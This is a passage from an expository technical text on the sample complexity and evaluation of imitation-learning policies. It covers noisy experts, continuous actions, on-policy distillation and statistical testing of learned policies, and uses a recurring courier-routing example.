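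They also prove that when every step earns a reward, no learner can in general achieve a loss below order H/n, even with only two candidate policies and two states. Asking the expert for corrections during training does not change this limit, but it can help when each step has its own parameters, because the corrections show the learner how to recover from its errors. The factor R in the bound then becomes the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. For a courier who can always turn round after a wrong turn, this may be a few minutes instead of the whole day.

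Foster and colleagues trained policies to imitate a simulated walking robot for 50 to 500 steps and an Atari player for 50 to 300. After they scaled the total reward to be comparable, the policies' regret for a given number of trajectories stayed about the same or fell slightly as the tasks got longer. Both tasks used the same policy at every step, as the theory requires. The theory also assumes that the policy class contains the expert, and Foster and colleagues expect compounding errors to still occur in practice when it does not.

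### Taking the most probable action or sampling one

A policy that outputs probabilities can either sample an action or always take the most probable one (acting greedily). Let p(s) be the total probability the policy gives to actions other than the expert's. A sampled action differs from the expert's with probability E[p(s)].

If the greedy action is not the expert's, it must have at least as much probability as the expert's action. The expert's action therefore has a probability of at most 1/2, and p(s) is at least 1/2. The greedy policy can thus err only in contexts where p(s) ≥ 1/2, which gives

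P(greedy action ≠ a⋆(s)) ≤ 2E[p(s)].

The factor of two is necessary. If a policy always gives 51% probability to a wrong action and 49% to the expert's, sampling errs 51% of the time and acting greedily errs every time. If the probabilities are reversed, sampling errs 49% of the time and acting greedily never errs.

The log loss on new contexts gives a slightly better bound. Whenever the greedy action is wrong, the loss −log(1−p(s)) is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average log loss of 0.01 therefore limits the greedy policy's mismatch to about 1.4% and the sampled policy's to 1%.

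The factor of two also holds for whole trajectories. If the greedy policy disagrees with the expert at any step of a trajectory, the sampled policy has at least a 50% chance of disagreeing at that step. The bound of Foster and colleagues therefore applies to the greedy policy with 16 in place of 8.

On long tasks, acting greedily can be much better than this bound suggests. If a policy gives the expert's action a probability of 99% at each of 100 steps, sampling departs from the expert's actions at least once in about 63% of runs, while the greedy policy follows them exactly. This advantage depends on the expert being deterministic.

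To turn a linear score into probabilities, we can make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The greedy action is still the highest-scoring one. On the later courier morning, the incenter estimate gave her route a lead of 0.78, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. Doubling θ̂ raises this to 83% without changing the greedy action. When the expert is noiseless and θ ranks every demonstrated action strictly first, making θ longer always reduces the log loss. The loss therefore has no minimum unless the learner limits the length of θ.

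### Continuous actions

Exact agreement is usually the wrong goal when actions are continuous. If an expert steers by 4.2 degrees and a learned policy by 4.2001, the difference is harmless but counts as a mismatch. A policy fitted by regression will almost never choose exactly the expert's angle, so its mismatch probability is 1 however accurate it is. The incenter guarantee still works in some continuous problems, such as when the best action is always a corner of a polygon.

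The natural alternative is to measure the distance between the policy's action and the expert's, but small distances can grow during a long task. Suppose a vehicle's deviation from the expert's path halves at each step if the policy does not react to it, but the learned policy steers further away and adds the full deviation again. The deviation then grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, from 0.001 metres to 3.3 metres after 20 steps. If the expert never leaves the path, the demonstrations do not show how to react to a deviation, and the policy's error on them stays tiny.

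Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that even well-designed learners can have this problem. Even if the effects of disturbances die out exponentially fast and the expert is smooth and deterministic, every method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from the expert's data alone can produce one whose error in use is exponentially larger in H than its error on that data. The exceptions are policies that are not smooth, use more than the current state or randomise in a way that depends strongly on the state, and experts whose demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these exceptions help explain the success in robotics of committing to several actions at a time and of diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise.

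Another common approach is to divide the actions into finitely many bins, which makes exact agreement meaningful again. The linear model can handle this when, for example, the expert's ideal steering angle is a weighted sum ⟨w, s⟩ of the measurements s and the expert uses the closest bin value a. That value maximises −a² + 2a⟨w, s⟩, a linear score with features −a² and 2as. With nine measurements the model has ten parameters, so 1,568 trajectories are enough for the guarantee in the table above, however narrow the bins are.

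This requires the expert to steer with the rounded angles during the demonstrations. If the expert steers freely and the firm rounds the recorded angles afterwards, the policy may choose the right bin at every step of the expert's run and still follow a different path when it acts alone. With bins one degree wide, each action can differ from the expert's by up to half a degree, and collecting more data does not remove this difference.

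Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse how the rounding error and the error from limited data combine over a long task. Let q be the largest rounding error. For a deterministic expert, they prove that no learner in a broad class can guarantee a loss smaller than order

H(1/n + q).

Their upper bounds require that the system dampens disturbances and that the policy behaves similarly in similar states. For randomised policies, the rounding error then adds a term of order H²q to the error from limited data. For deterministic policies, this term can grow only linearly with H if the expert's actions change slowly enough from one state to the next. In both cases the loss grows far more slowly than the exponential rate that Simchowitz and colleagues describe.

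How the bins are chosen also matters. Equal bins move every action by at most q. A quantizer learned from data, as some robotics systems use, may have the same small average error on the expert's states but move a few actions a long way. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert in which such a quantizer causes a large loss at every step, even with unlimited demonstrations. The rare large errors take the policy into states where the quantizer is much less accurate, so a low average error on the expert's data does not show that the quantizer is safe to use.

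Cao and Xie also propose a method that does not require the policy to be smooth. It learns a model of how the state changes, simulates a complete run from the starting state and carries out the simulated actions without reacting to what happens. The simulated run stays close to the expert's data, and the stability of the system keeps the real run close to the simulated one. The rounding error then contributes only order Hq, which matches the lower bound. But learning the model can be difficult over many steps, so they suggest simulating only short stretches at a time.

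## When the expert makes mistakes

The guarantees so far require an expert who takes the best action every time. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, give three reasons why real records don't meet this requirement: someone may have recorded the decision wrongly, the decision-maker may have chosen badly, or the model may leave out something that mattered to the choice. Any of these can leave the learner with no parameter consistent with all the records. The learner can look for a policy that agrees with most of them, but because the records contain mistakes, that policy may not do what the expert intended.

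### One wrong morning

The courier's choices on the first two mornings are consistent only with a w between 3 and 7.5. On the third morning, she can take a route of 60 minutes with 2 bad stops or one of 70 minutes with 1. With her true w of 5, the shorter route scores −70 and the longer one −75. She misreads the traffic and takes the longer route, which is the best choice only if w is at least 10, so no value of w fits all three mornings.

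Letting both weights vary does not help. With θ = (p, q), the first morning requires 3p ≤ q ≤ 14p, so p cannot be negative. The second requires q ≤ 7.5p and the third q ≥ 10p. Together they force p and q to be zero, but Θ excludes the zero vector, which also never meets the incenter's margin. Neither program has a solution, so the theorems about their solutions no longer apply.

Collecting more data makes this more likely. If the courier errs on 1% of mornings, the chance that 1,568 mornings contain no mistake is about one in seven million. Some mistakes, like the earlier one that implied w was at least 6, don't contradict anything, but a large data set will usually contain one that does. Calafiore's version of the scenario theorem allows for programs without a solution, but it only bounds the probability that a solution exists and has a high violation probability, so it doesn't help a firm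 whose program has no solution.

### Discarding demonstrations

The learner can discard r of the T demonstrations and solve the program with the rest. Calafiore proves that, if the remaining program has a solution θ̂, the probability that θ̂ violates a fresh constraint too often is still limited:

P_data( V(θ̂) > ε ) ≤ C(r+ζ−1, r) Σ C(T,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(T−i), with i running from 0 to r+ζ−1.

Here ζ is the largest number of support constraints the program can have. It is at most the number of free coordinates, plus one if the program has no solution for some data sets. The set-level program has d−1 free coordinates, so ζ is at most d even with a noisy expert. When r = 0, the formula reduces to the familiar one.

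The proof adapts the one for r = 0. Suppose ζ demonstrations support a solution with violation probability α. The probability that this solution violates r particular demonstrations and satisfies the other T−ζ−r is α^r (1−α)^(T−ζ−r). Summing this over every supporting group and every choice of r discarded demonstrations gives the formula.

The argument requires that the final solution violate every discarded demonstration and that the discarding rule not depend on the order of the records. The learner can use any rule that meets these conditions, such as repeatedly dropping the demonstration whose removal lowers J the most. The learner must fix r in advance, but a firm that wants to try several values can divide β among them. This loosens the bound only slightly, because β affects it logarithmically.

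In Calafiore's table for ζ = 5 and β = 10⁻⁹, a learner with ε = 0.01 needs 3,134 demonstrations if it discards none, 5,980 if it discards 10 and 21,060 if it discards 100. It can therefore discard 0.17% of its demonstrations in the second case and 0.47% in the third. This share approaches ε as the data set grows but always stays below it.

The rule may discard a correct choice and keep a mistake. In the courier example, dropping either the second or the third morning restores a solution, and the bound applies equally whichever one the learner drops. With J(w) = w², the learner drops the third and returns w = 3. With J(w) = (w − 12)², it drops the second, when the expert chose correctly, keeps the mistake and returns w = 12.

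It can do so because it concerns the action the courier would demonstrate on a fresh morning, which may itself be a mistake. If she errs on 10% of mornings, even her true parameter violates 10% of fresh constraints, so no valid certificate can give an error level much below 10%. With 10,000 mornings, Calafiore's table allows 735 discards for ε = 0.1 and 1,629 for ε = 0.2. Discarding all of her roughly 1,000 mistakes therefore supports an error level between 0.1 and 0.2.

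### Allowing slack

Instead of dropping demonstrations, the learner can relax all of them by the same amount γ, as in the appendix on approximate solutions in the earlier version of Fatemi and colleagues' paper:

minimise J(θ,γ) over θ in Θ and all γ, subject to ℓ_θ(s_t, a_t) ≤ γ for t = 1, …, T.

A large enough γ always makes this feasible. If T meets the requirement for d+1 variables, and the features are bounded and satisfy covariance diversity, the full bound on action-level mismatch, with confidence 1−β, is

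P(a⋆(s) ≠ â(s)) ≤ εB²/λ + γ̂²/(λ‖θ̂‖²).

The proof is the same as the earlier one for covariance diversity, except that the policy's action may now lead the expert's by up to γ̂ in the contexts where the lead used to be zero. This adds γ̂² to the bound on the average squared lead.

This result does not guarantee anything for noisy data, because the proof assumes that every demonstrated action is the expert's best action. The slack only covers a learner that has not solved the program exactly. The result also relies on covariance diversity, which fails whenever there is anything to learn. Fatemi and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations to future work.

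The courier's three mornings show what happens if a firm uses the formula anyway. With the weight on minutes fixed at 1, the smallest possible slack is γ = 1.67, at w = 8.33. One mistake has moved the estimate outside the interval from 3 to 7.5. Ten more mornings like the second would not move it back, because γ depends only on the worst violation. If routes never differ by more than 4 bad stops, λ can be at most 16, at which the slack term is only about 0.0025. Yet the policy is wrong on every morning when the best route changes at a value of w between 5 and 8.33.

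### From recorded actions to intended ones

To recover what the expert intended, the learner needs mistakes to be less common than correct choices. Suppose there are two actions, and in context s the expert takes the wrong one with probability η(s), which is at most η < 1/2. A policy that picks the intended action disagrees with the record with probability η(s), and a policy that picks the other one disagrees with probability 1−η(s). The excess error of a policy is how much more often it disagrees with the records than the intended policy would. It equals

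E[ (1−2η(s)) · 1{â(s) ≠ a⋆(s)} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since 1−2η(s) is at least 1−2η, it follows that

P(â(s) ≠ a⋆(s)) ≤ (excess error)/(1−2η).

An excess error of 1% means that the policy departs from the intended action in at most 1.25% of contexts when η = 0.1, and in at most 10% when η = 0.45.

This makes a certificate from discarded constraints more useful. Suppose the courier errs with probability 10% every morning, and a firm has used the incenter's margin to certify that its policy disagrees with her recorded choice on at most 12% of mornings. The excess error is then at most 2%, so the policy misses her intended route on at most 2.5% of mornings, whereas adding the two rates would give a limit of 22%. To get the 2.5% limit, the firm must know how often she errs, not just an upper limit. If 10% is only the upper limit and she actually errs on 5%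 of mornings, the excess error could be 7% and the mismatch 8.75%.

With more than two actions, the gap between the probabilities of the intended action and the next most likely one replaces 1−2η. An expert who takes the intended action only 40% of the time can still teach it if they take no other action more than 30% of the time. Systematic mistakes are worse than frequent ones. If the courier takes the wrong route on 60% of rainy mornings, that route is the most common one in the records for those mornings, and more records make the learner more likely to choose it.

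### Why noise can slow learning

A single disagreement with the records rules out a policy only when there is no noise. Otherwise, the learner has to compare how often each policy disagrees with the records, and only contexts where two policies differ help to separate them. If a wrong policy differs from the intended one in a fraction m of contexts, about mT of the T demonstrations are informative, and each of these favours the intended policy with probability at least 1−η.

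Suppose the learner has K candidate policies, one of which is the intended one, and picks the candidate with the fewest disagreements. A Chernoff bound shows that a candidate with mismatch m does at least as well as the intended policy with probability at most

(1 − m(1 − 2√(η(1−η))))^T.

With η = 0 this is (1−m)^T, the noiseless formula. Requiring the probabilities for all K candidates to add up to at most β gives, with confidence 1−β, a mismatch with the intended action of at most

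2 log(K/β) / (T(1−2η)²).

The rate is still 1/T, but the constant grows quickly as η approaches one half. The table uses the exact form of the bound with 1,000 candidates.

| Error rate η | 1−2η | Largest mismatch at 1% excess error | Demonstrations for at most 1% mismatch, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 986 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.25% | 2,471 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 10% | about 198,000 |

If η can be arbitrarily close to one half, the 1/T rate disappears. Suppose the error rate is the same in every context, and write g for the gap 1−2η. The excess error is g times the mismatch, so it is at most g and also at most 2 log(K/β)/(Tg). The worst case for the learner is when these two limits are equal, at g = √(2 log(K/β)/T). The excess error is then only guaranteed to be at most g, and the policy could miss the intended action in every context without violating the bound. Halving this worst-case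 limit takes four times as many demonstrations. No method can do much better, because T coin tosses are too few to detect a bias much smaller than 1/√T. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and β = 0.05, the worst-case limit on the excess error is 4.5%.

Real experts probably err most when the options are nearly equal. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) models this by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(b × value), where a larger b means a more careful expert. A courier with b = 1 per minute who chooses between two routes picks the worse one 10% of the time when it is 2.2 minutes slower, and 45% of the time when it is 0.2 minutes slower. The paper assumes that in every state the best action is better than the others by at least some minimum amount. Under this assumption, if the expert is careful enough and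 there is enough data, the expert's most frequent action in each commonly visited state is very likely to be the best one.

The learner can still do well without a minimum lead if close calls are rare. Suppose the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes and the excess error is 1%. The gap is below 0.22 only when the lead is under about 0.45 minutes, which happens on 4.5% of mornings. Mismatches on the other mornings add at most 0.01/0.22, or about 4.5%. The total mismatch is at most about 9%, and each error in a close call loses less than half a minute.

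### Losses that converge to the wrong answer

Minimising the number of disagreements is statistically sound but difficult, because the count jumps as θ changes. Many methods instead minimise a convex loss, such as the average slack needed per demonstration. Aswani and colleagues prove that two earlier such methods, one by Keshavarz and others and one by Bertsimas and others, are inconsistent under noise, so their estimates converge to wrong values as the amount of data grows.

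A calculation with the courier, which is not from their paper, shows how this can happen. Each morning she can avoid one bad stop by driving x extra minutes, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 20. Her true w is 5, so she means to take the longer route when x is below 5, but she errs on 10% of mornings whatever x is. The learner minimises the average suboptimality gap. When she wrongly takes a long detour, the gap can be as large as 20 − w, whereas wrongly refusing a short one costs at most w. The long detours therefore pull the estimate upwards. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

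0.1 × 5 + 0.9(w − 5) − 0.1(20 − w) = 0,

so w = 6. With unlimited data, the policy still takes the wrong route whenever x is between 5 and 6, which is 5% of mornings. With an error rate of 45%, the estimate would be 9.5 and the policy would be wrong on 22.5% of mornings. Counting disagreements gives w = 5 in both cases.

Aswani and colleagues measure the squared distance between the recorded decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under θ. For two routes coded as 0 and 1, this is the number of disagreements, apart from ties. They prove that the resulting estimates are consistent under certain conditions, one of which is that the data can identify the true parameter. The set of parameters must still exclude the zero vector, because its loss is always zero.

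Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising their loss is NP-hard in general, although the noiseless problem can be solved in polynomial time. One of their two algorithms enumerates parameter values and is practical for at most four or five parameters. The other first smooths the noisy decisions and runs in polynomial time.

### Long tasks and on-policy distillation

An expert's mistakes do more damage in long tasks because they change what happens next. If the courier errs at 1% of her decisions and a run has 100 decisions, about 63% of her runs contain a mistake. The earlier guarantee for long tasks treated each run as one demonstration, so the learner would have to discard those runs, which make up most of its data.

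Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse this problem. In their model, the expert follows the intended policy π⋆ with probability 1−η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν:

π⋆_η(a|s) = (1−η) π⋆(a|s) + η ν(a|s).

The goal is to match π⋆, but the learner sees only the noisy expert. Sriraman and colleagues measure the learner's error by the squared Hellinger distance between its distribution of runs and that of π⋆. This squared distance lies between 0 and 1. If π⋆ is deterministic, the lost reward is at most a constant times R times the squared distance, where R is again the largest total reward of a run.

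Suppose first that the learner has only recorded runs, but knows η and ν. It can add the known noise to each of K candidate policies and choose the one that makes the records most probable. For a deterministic expert, its error after n runs is, with confidence 1−β, at most of order

(1+η)(1−η)^(−H−2) log(K/β)/n.

The horizon H now appears in an exponent, so for η = 0.1 and H = 100 the factor in front of log(K/β)/n is about 51,000. Sriraman and colleagues prove that every method that uses only recorded runs needs exponentially many of them in the worst case, even when the noise is known. If one wrong turn takes the courier off her intended path for good, only about one run in 38,000 follows that path for all 100 steps, so the records contain almost no evidence about the last decisions.

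A learner can avoid this by choosing its own actions and asking the noisy expert what to do in each state it reaches. A wrong answer still gives the learner a wrong label, but it doesn't affect which state the learner reaches next. The factor that relates agreement with the noisy answers to agreement with π⋆ is then (1+η)/(1−η)² for any horizon, or about 1.4 in the same example. Foster and colleagues found that with a noiseless expert, such questions bring no improvement in the worst case.

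The number of rounds needed depends on what the learner knows about the noise. A method called NAIL handles any expert, including a randomised one, if η and ν are known. To reach an expected error of ε, it needs on the order of

H² log(K)/(ε²(1−η)²)

rounds, each consisting of one run with the expert's answers. The lower bound grows like H instead of H², so the right dependence on the horizon remains open.

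If the intended policy is deterministic, the learner need not know the noise. Suppose η is at most α and the noise never gives any single action a probability above ρ, with α(1+ρ) < 1. A second method then needs on the order of

log(K)/(ε(1−α(1+ρ))²)

rounds, with no dependence on H. The term 1−α(1+ρ) is the gap from the single-decision case. The intended action has a probability of at least 1−α and any other at most αρ. When noise always picks the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the gap is 1−2α. With α = 0.45, that is 0.1, but if the noise is spread evenly over 50 actions the gap is 0.54, and the formula requires about 29 times fewer rounds.

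This setting resembles on-policy distillation, a way of training language models in which a student model writes text and a teacher model gives its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one). Standard versions sample the student's text at random. The theory of Sriraman and colleagues suggests that the student should write during training the same way it will write in use, for example by always taking its most probable token, and that training should compare the teacher with a noisy version of the student.

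They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that erred at each token with probability 0.2. Their variants reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and standard distillation learned nothing after more than a million interactions. When the teacher made no errors, behaviour cloning learned fastest. The noisy teacher also produced only random tokens once the text contained an error, which the model in the theorems does not include. This particularly disadvantages a student that samples, because a single wrong token makes all later feedback useless.

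On school-level mathematics problems, the clean teacher solved about 60%. The noisy teacher was the same model sampled at a much higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, and solved none. When trained with the noisy teacher, only one of the two proposed variants learned to solve any problems. With the clean teacher, all the online methods did much better than behaviour cloning, which the theory for clean experts does not predict. That theory requires the student to be able to represent the teacher's policy, but the student here was a smaller model than the teacher and may not have been able to.

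## Checking agreement on held-out demonstrations

A firm can also set some demonstrations aside, train its policy on the rest, and count how often the policy disagrees with the courier on the held-out ones. This test requires only that the held-out contexts play no part in training and are independent draws from the distribution where the firm will use the policy. It does not need a noiseless expert, a linear score or a convex program, so it covers policies that the earlier guarantees do not, such as a neural network, the output of the Polyak method or a value of w that a manager picked by hand.

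### The exact bound from a test

Suppose the policy disagrees with the courier in k of n held-out contexts. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its mismatch is the value p for which

Σ C(n,i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i) = β, with i running from 0 to k.

If the true mismatch were higher than p, the chance of seeing k or fewer disagreements would be below β. The bound is therefore correct with confidence at least 1−β, for every n and every true mismatch. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to certify policies by testing them, because common approximations are unreliable when the failure probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, the textbook normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero when a test finds no failures.

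If the policy agrees with the expert in all n held-out contexts, the upper bound on the mismatch rate is 1 − β^(1/n) at confidence 1 − β. At 95% confidence, the mismatch rate is at most 1% if there are no disagreements in 299 contexts, and at most about 0.8% if there are three in 1,000. Neither bound depends on how many parameters the policy has.

The sum is the same as in the scenario theorem, with k+1 in place of d, so the two guarantees are easy to compare. Training a ten-parameter incenter policy on 1,568 demonstrations gives the same bound as testing a finished policy on 1,568 fresh contexts and finding nine disagreements.

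A policy's true mismatch rate must be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing the 299-context test, which allows no disagreements. A policy with a 0.5% rate passes only 22% of the time. A firm that expects a few errors can plan a longer test that allows up to one disagreement in 473 contexts, or up to nine in 1,568. The policy with a 0.5% rate passes the 1,568-context test about 74% of the time.

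Held-out demonstrations also can't be used for training. Suppose a firm has 1,568 demonstrations, trains on 1,269 and tests on 299. In the strip problem with ten free weights, ten demonstrations determine the solution for the full data set. The test finds no disagreement only if all ten are in the training set, which happens about 12% of the time. The guarantee based on d is more useful for such a problem. For an easier problem, the test can show that the policy is far better than that guarantee implies. A firm can compute each bound with β/2 and use the lower one.

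### What a test cannot do

A firm can use the formula N(ε,β) to calculate how many demonstrations to collect before it collects any. It can't get this number from a test, because it has no policy to test until it has collected the demonstrations.

A firm also cannot reuse a test set freely. A policy with a mismatch of 1.5% has about a 1% chance of passing the 299-context test. If a firm tests 20 such policies and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 20%. Dividing β by the number of policies corrects for this. With 20 policies, the test only has to about double in size, and any policy with no disagreements in 597 contexts can be certified.

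The correction also works when the firm develops the policies one after another, provided it learns only that each one failed and stops at the first that passes. The twentieth policy is then whichever one the firm would build after 19 failures, so the list of candidates does not depend on the details of the test set. If the engineers look at the mornings where a policy failed and adjust it to them, the list does depend on those details, and they need new contexts.

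Extending a test after a bad result causes a similar problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, point out that adding trials to an inconclusive test and reanalysing it is a form of p-hacking. Suppose a firm tests 299 contexts, finds one disagreement, and continues to 473, hoping to find no more. A policy with a mismatch of just over 1% then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

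A sequential test allows the firm to check the results after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare a new policy with an old one by keeping a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials they multiply it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the trials. If the new policy is no better, the expected value of this factor is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the firm can stop as soon as it does.

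The same principle gives a sequential test of agreement. The test multiplies the evidence by 0.999/0.99 after each agreement and by 0.1 after each disagreement. If the mismatch is 1% or more, the expected factor is again at most 1. The evidence reaches 20 after 332 contexts without a disagreement, or after 587 with one. The fixed tests need 299 and 473, so being able to stop at any time requires some additional contexts.

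A test result applies only to the distribution the test sampled. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. With other objects present, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate at 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound fell to 3.5%. In simulation, changing the colours of the can and the floor made one policy perform much worse, while changing the colour of a cube hardly affected another. Such effects are hard to predict, so a firm that moves its policy to another city has to test it there.

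### Testing robot policies

Robot studies usually count completed tasks instead of matching actions, since exact agreement means little when actions are continuous. The binomial bound still applies if each run of the task counts as one trial. But trials on real robots are slow, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies use only about 20 to 40. If a robot succeeds in all 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 14%.

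Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) finds that published benchmarks often leave out confidence intervals or the number of trials.

There are several ways to learn more from the same number of trials. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the Clopper–Pearson bound. The usual bound generally holds with a higher probability than its stated confidence, because the number of successes is a whole number. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count makes the confidence exact, but two teams with the same results may then report different bounds.

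A score for partial progress is more informative than success or failure. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed a study of two policies on five simulated tasks, with 2,000 planned trials. The 2025 sequential test, which uses only success or failure, needed 1,280 trials, while their own test needed 598 when it used partial scores. On real robots, with 500 planned trials, the two tests needed 376 and 286. An older sequential method did about as well with the partial scores, needing 604 trials in simulation and 260 on real robots, so most of the saving comes from the scores and not from the new test.

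Badithela and colleagues estimate a policy's real-world performance by running it in many simulated environments and repeating a small number of them with the real robot. Their estimate is the average simulated score plus the average difference (real minus simulated) in the repeated environments. If the policy succeeds in 80% of all simulations, but in the repeated environments it succeeds 82% of the time in simulation and 74% in reality, the estimate is 72%. The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is biased. In their experiments, the method needed 20–25% fewer real trials, but it gives no benefit when the simulator predicts real outcomes poorly.

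### Counting support constraints after training

A third kind of bound needs no held-out data and can improve on the guarantee based on d. The scenario theorem allows for as many support constraints as there are parameters, but a trained policy may depend on fewer. In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, Campi and Garatti (2016) base the error level on k, the number of support constraints counted after training. To find k, the learner removes each demonstration whose constraint holds with equality, one at a time, and checks whether the solution changes.

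For T demonstrations, let t be the only solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/(T+1)) Σ C(m,k) t^(m−k) = C(T,k) t^(T−k), with m running from k to T.

The error level is then ε(k) = 1 − t. With confidence 1−β, the solution violates a fresh constraint with probability at most ε(k). This bounds the set-level mismatch for the program without a margin, and for the incenter program it also bounds the action-level mismatch.

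The equation is easier to use in terms of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Rearranging it gives

P(exactly k+1 heads in T+1 tosses) = (β/(k+1)) × P(at least k+1 heads in T+1 tosses).

Suppose a firm has 500 mornings, ten parameters and β = 0.05, and finds three support constraints. If a coin lands heads with probability ε, the chance of exactly four heads in 501 tosses must be 0.0125 times the chance of at least four. This holds at ε = 2.12%, where the two chances are about 1.24% and 99.4%. The firm can therefore guarantee a mismatch of at most about 2.1%, compared with 3.1% from the number of parameters, d, alone.

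With six support constraints the two bounds are almost equal, and with all ten the new bound is worse, at 4.3%. The firm must therefore choose its formula before training or divide β between the two. The new bound compares better when β is very small. Campi and Garatti computed the smallest sphere enclosing 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. This problem has 101 variables, and they found 28 support constraints. For β = 10⁻⁶, their formula gives a bound of 6.71% on the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere, compared with 15.17% for the bound based on the number of variables. The true probability was 3.67%.

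Campi and Garatti show that replacing d with k in the original theorem, which would give 5.97% for the sphere, is invalid. A problem that can have 101 support constraints and happens to have 28 is riskier than one that can never have more than 28. Their proof extends the 2008 symmetry argument, which determined a single unknown distribution. The new proof involves a separate unknown distribution for each possible k, and the symmetry equations don't determine them all. They therefore find an upper bound on the failure probability over all distributions that satisfy the equations, and choose ε(k) to keep this bound at or below β.

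The formula depends on T and k but not on d, and Campi and Garatti prove a version for problems with any number of variables. This could help with the routing cost that has 2,500 weights, where 1,000 routes are too few for a useful guarantee based on d. If only 28 of those routes turned out to be support constraints, the 6.71% bound would apply.

The theorem also requires that the support constraints alone give the same solution as all the constraints together. This usually holds in convex problems with continuous contexts. It can fail when contexts repeat, because copies of the same morning do not count as support constraints even when they determine the solution.

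The confidence level also applies to all data sets together, not separately to those with a particular k. Campi and Garatti construct a problem where the bound is wrong for every data set with exactly one support constraint. The theorem guarantees only that such data sets are rare.

### The simulations of Fatemi and colleagues

Fatemi and colleagues tested their theory on simulated experts with 15 actions and 5, 10 or 20 parameters. They trained three estimators (the shortest consistent vector, the incenter and the Polyak method) on up to 300 demonstrations. They measured each policy's disagreement with the expert on 1,000 fresh contexts and averaged the results over ten runs.

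The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/T and was larger with more parameters, as the theory predicts. The incenter outperformed the other two estimators for all three numbers of parameters. The average error stayed below the theoretical bound for β = 0.1. At 300 demonstrations, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 2.6%, 4.7% and 8.5% on the mismatch for 5, 10 and 20 parameters.

These results support the 1/T rate better than they support the confidence level. The theorem limits how often a data set leads to an error above the bound, but the plotted curves show averages over data sets. Ten runs are also too few to check a failure probability of 0.1. Even if none of them exceeded the bound, the true failure probability could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is at most 10% at the same confidence would take 29 runs without a failure.

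The simulations also cannot show the difference between set-level and action-level error, because ties on fresh contexts have probability zero in this design. An experiment that could show it needs trade-offs that recur exactly. Suppose that each morning a courier can avoid one, two or three bad stops by driving a whole number of extra minutes from 1 to 15, with all 45 combinations equally likely. Her true w is 5.3, so she is never indifferent.

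A learner that picks the smallest consistent w soon reaches w = 5 and stays there. Its set-level mismatch is then zero, but the two routes tie on three of the 45 combinations: 5 minutes for one stop, 10 for two and 15 for three. The action-level mismatch is zero if the tie-breaking rule picks the longer route, but stays at 6.7% if it picks the shorter one, however many mornings the firm records. Once the data have narrowed w to between 5 and 5.5, the incenter lies strictly inside that interval and makes no errors under either rule. Running this experiment alongside the original would separate two possible advantages of the margin, since only the new design has ties to remove.

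### What to report

A report on a learned policy should state its tie-breaking rule, the share of test contexts with ties, and both mismatch rates. In the experiment above, a typical test of the smallest-w learner on 1,000 mornings might find 67 ties, 67 wrong routes, and no morning when the courier's route is outside the learned argmax set. The upper bounds, each at 95% confidence, are then 0.3% for set-level mismatch and 8.1% for action-level mismatch. Reporting only the set-level rate would hide all the policy's errors, and including the number of ties would show that a different tie-breaking rule might remove them. Because rounding may give slightly different scores to actions that should tie, the report should also give the tolerance for counting scores as tied.

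The numbers of disagreements and contexts are more useful than a percentage alone, because readers can use them to compute a bound at whatever confidence level they need. Readers also need to know whether the firm fixed the test size in advance, how many policies it tried on the same contexts, and where those contexts came from. For long tasks, they need to know whether one trial is a single decision or a complete run, since decisions within a run are not independent.

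Testing two policies on the same contexts removes some of the random variation from the comparison. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), for example, starts the expert and the learned policy from the same 100 initial conditions at each speed. It reports an interval for each success rate and another for the difference between them. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) counts the scenarios where only the new policy succeeds and those where only the reference does, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each. A policy passes if these bounds show that its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference's, after correcting for the number of policies tested.
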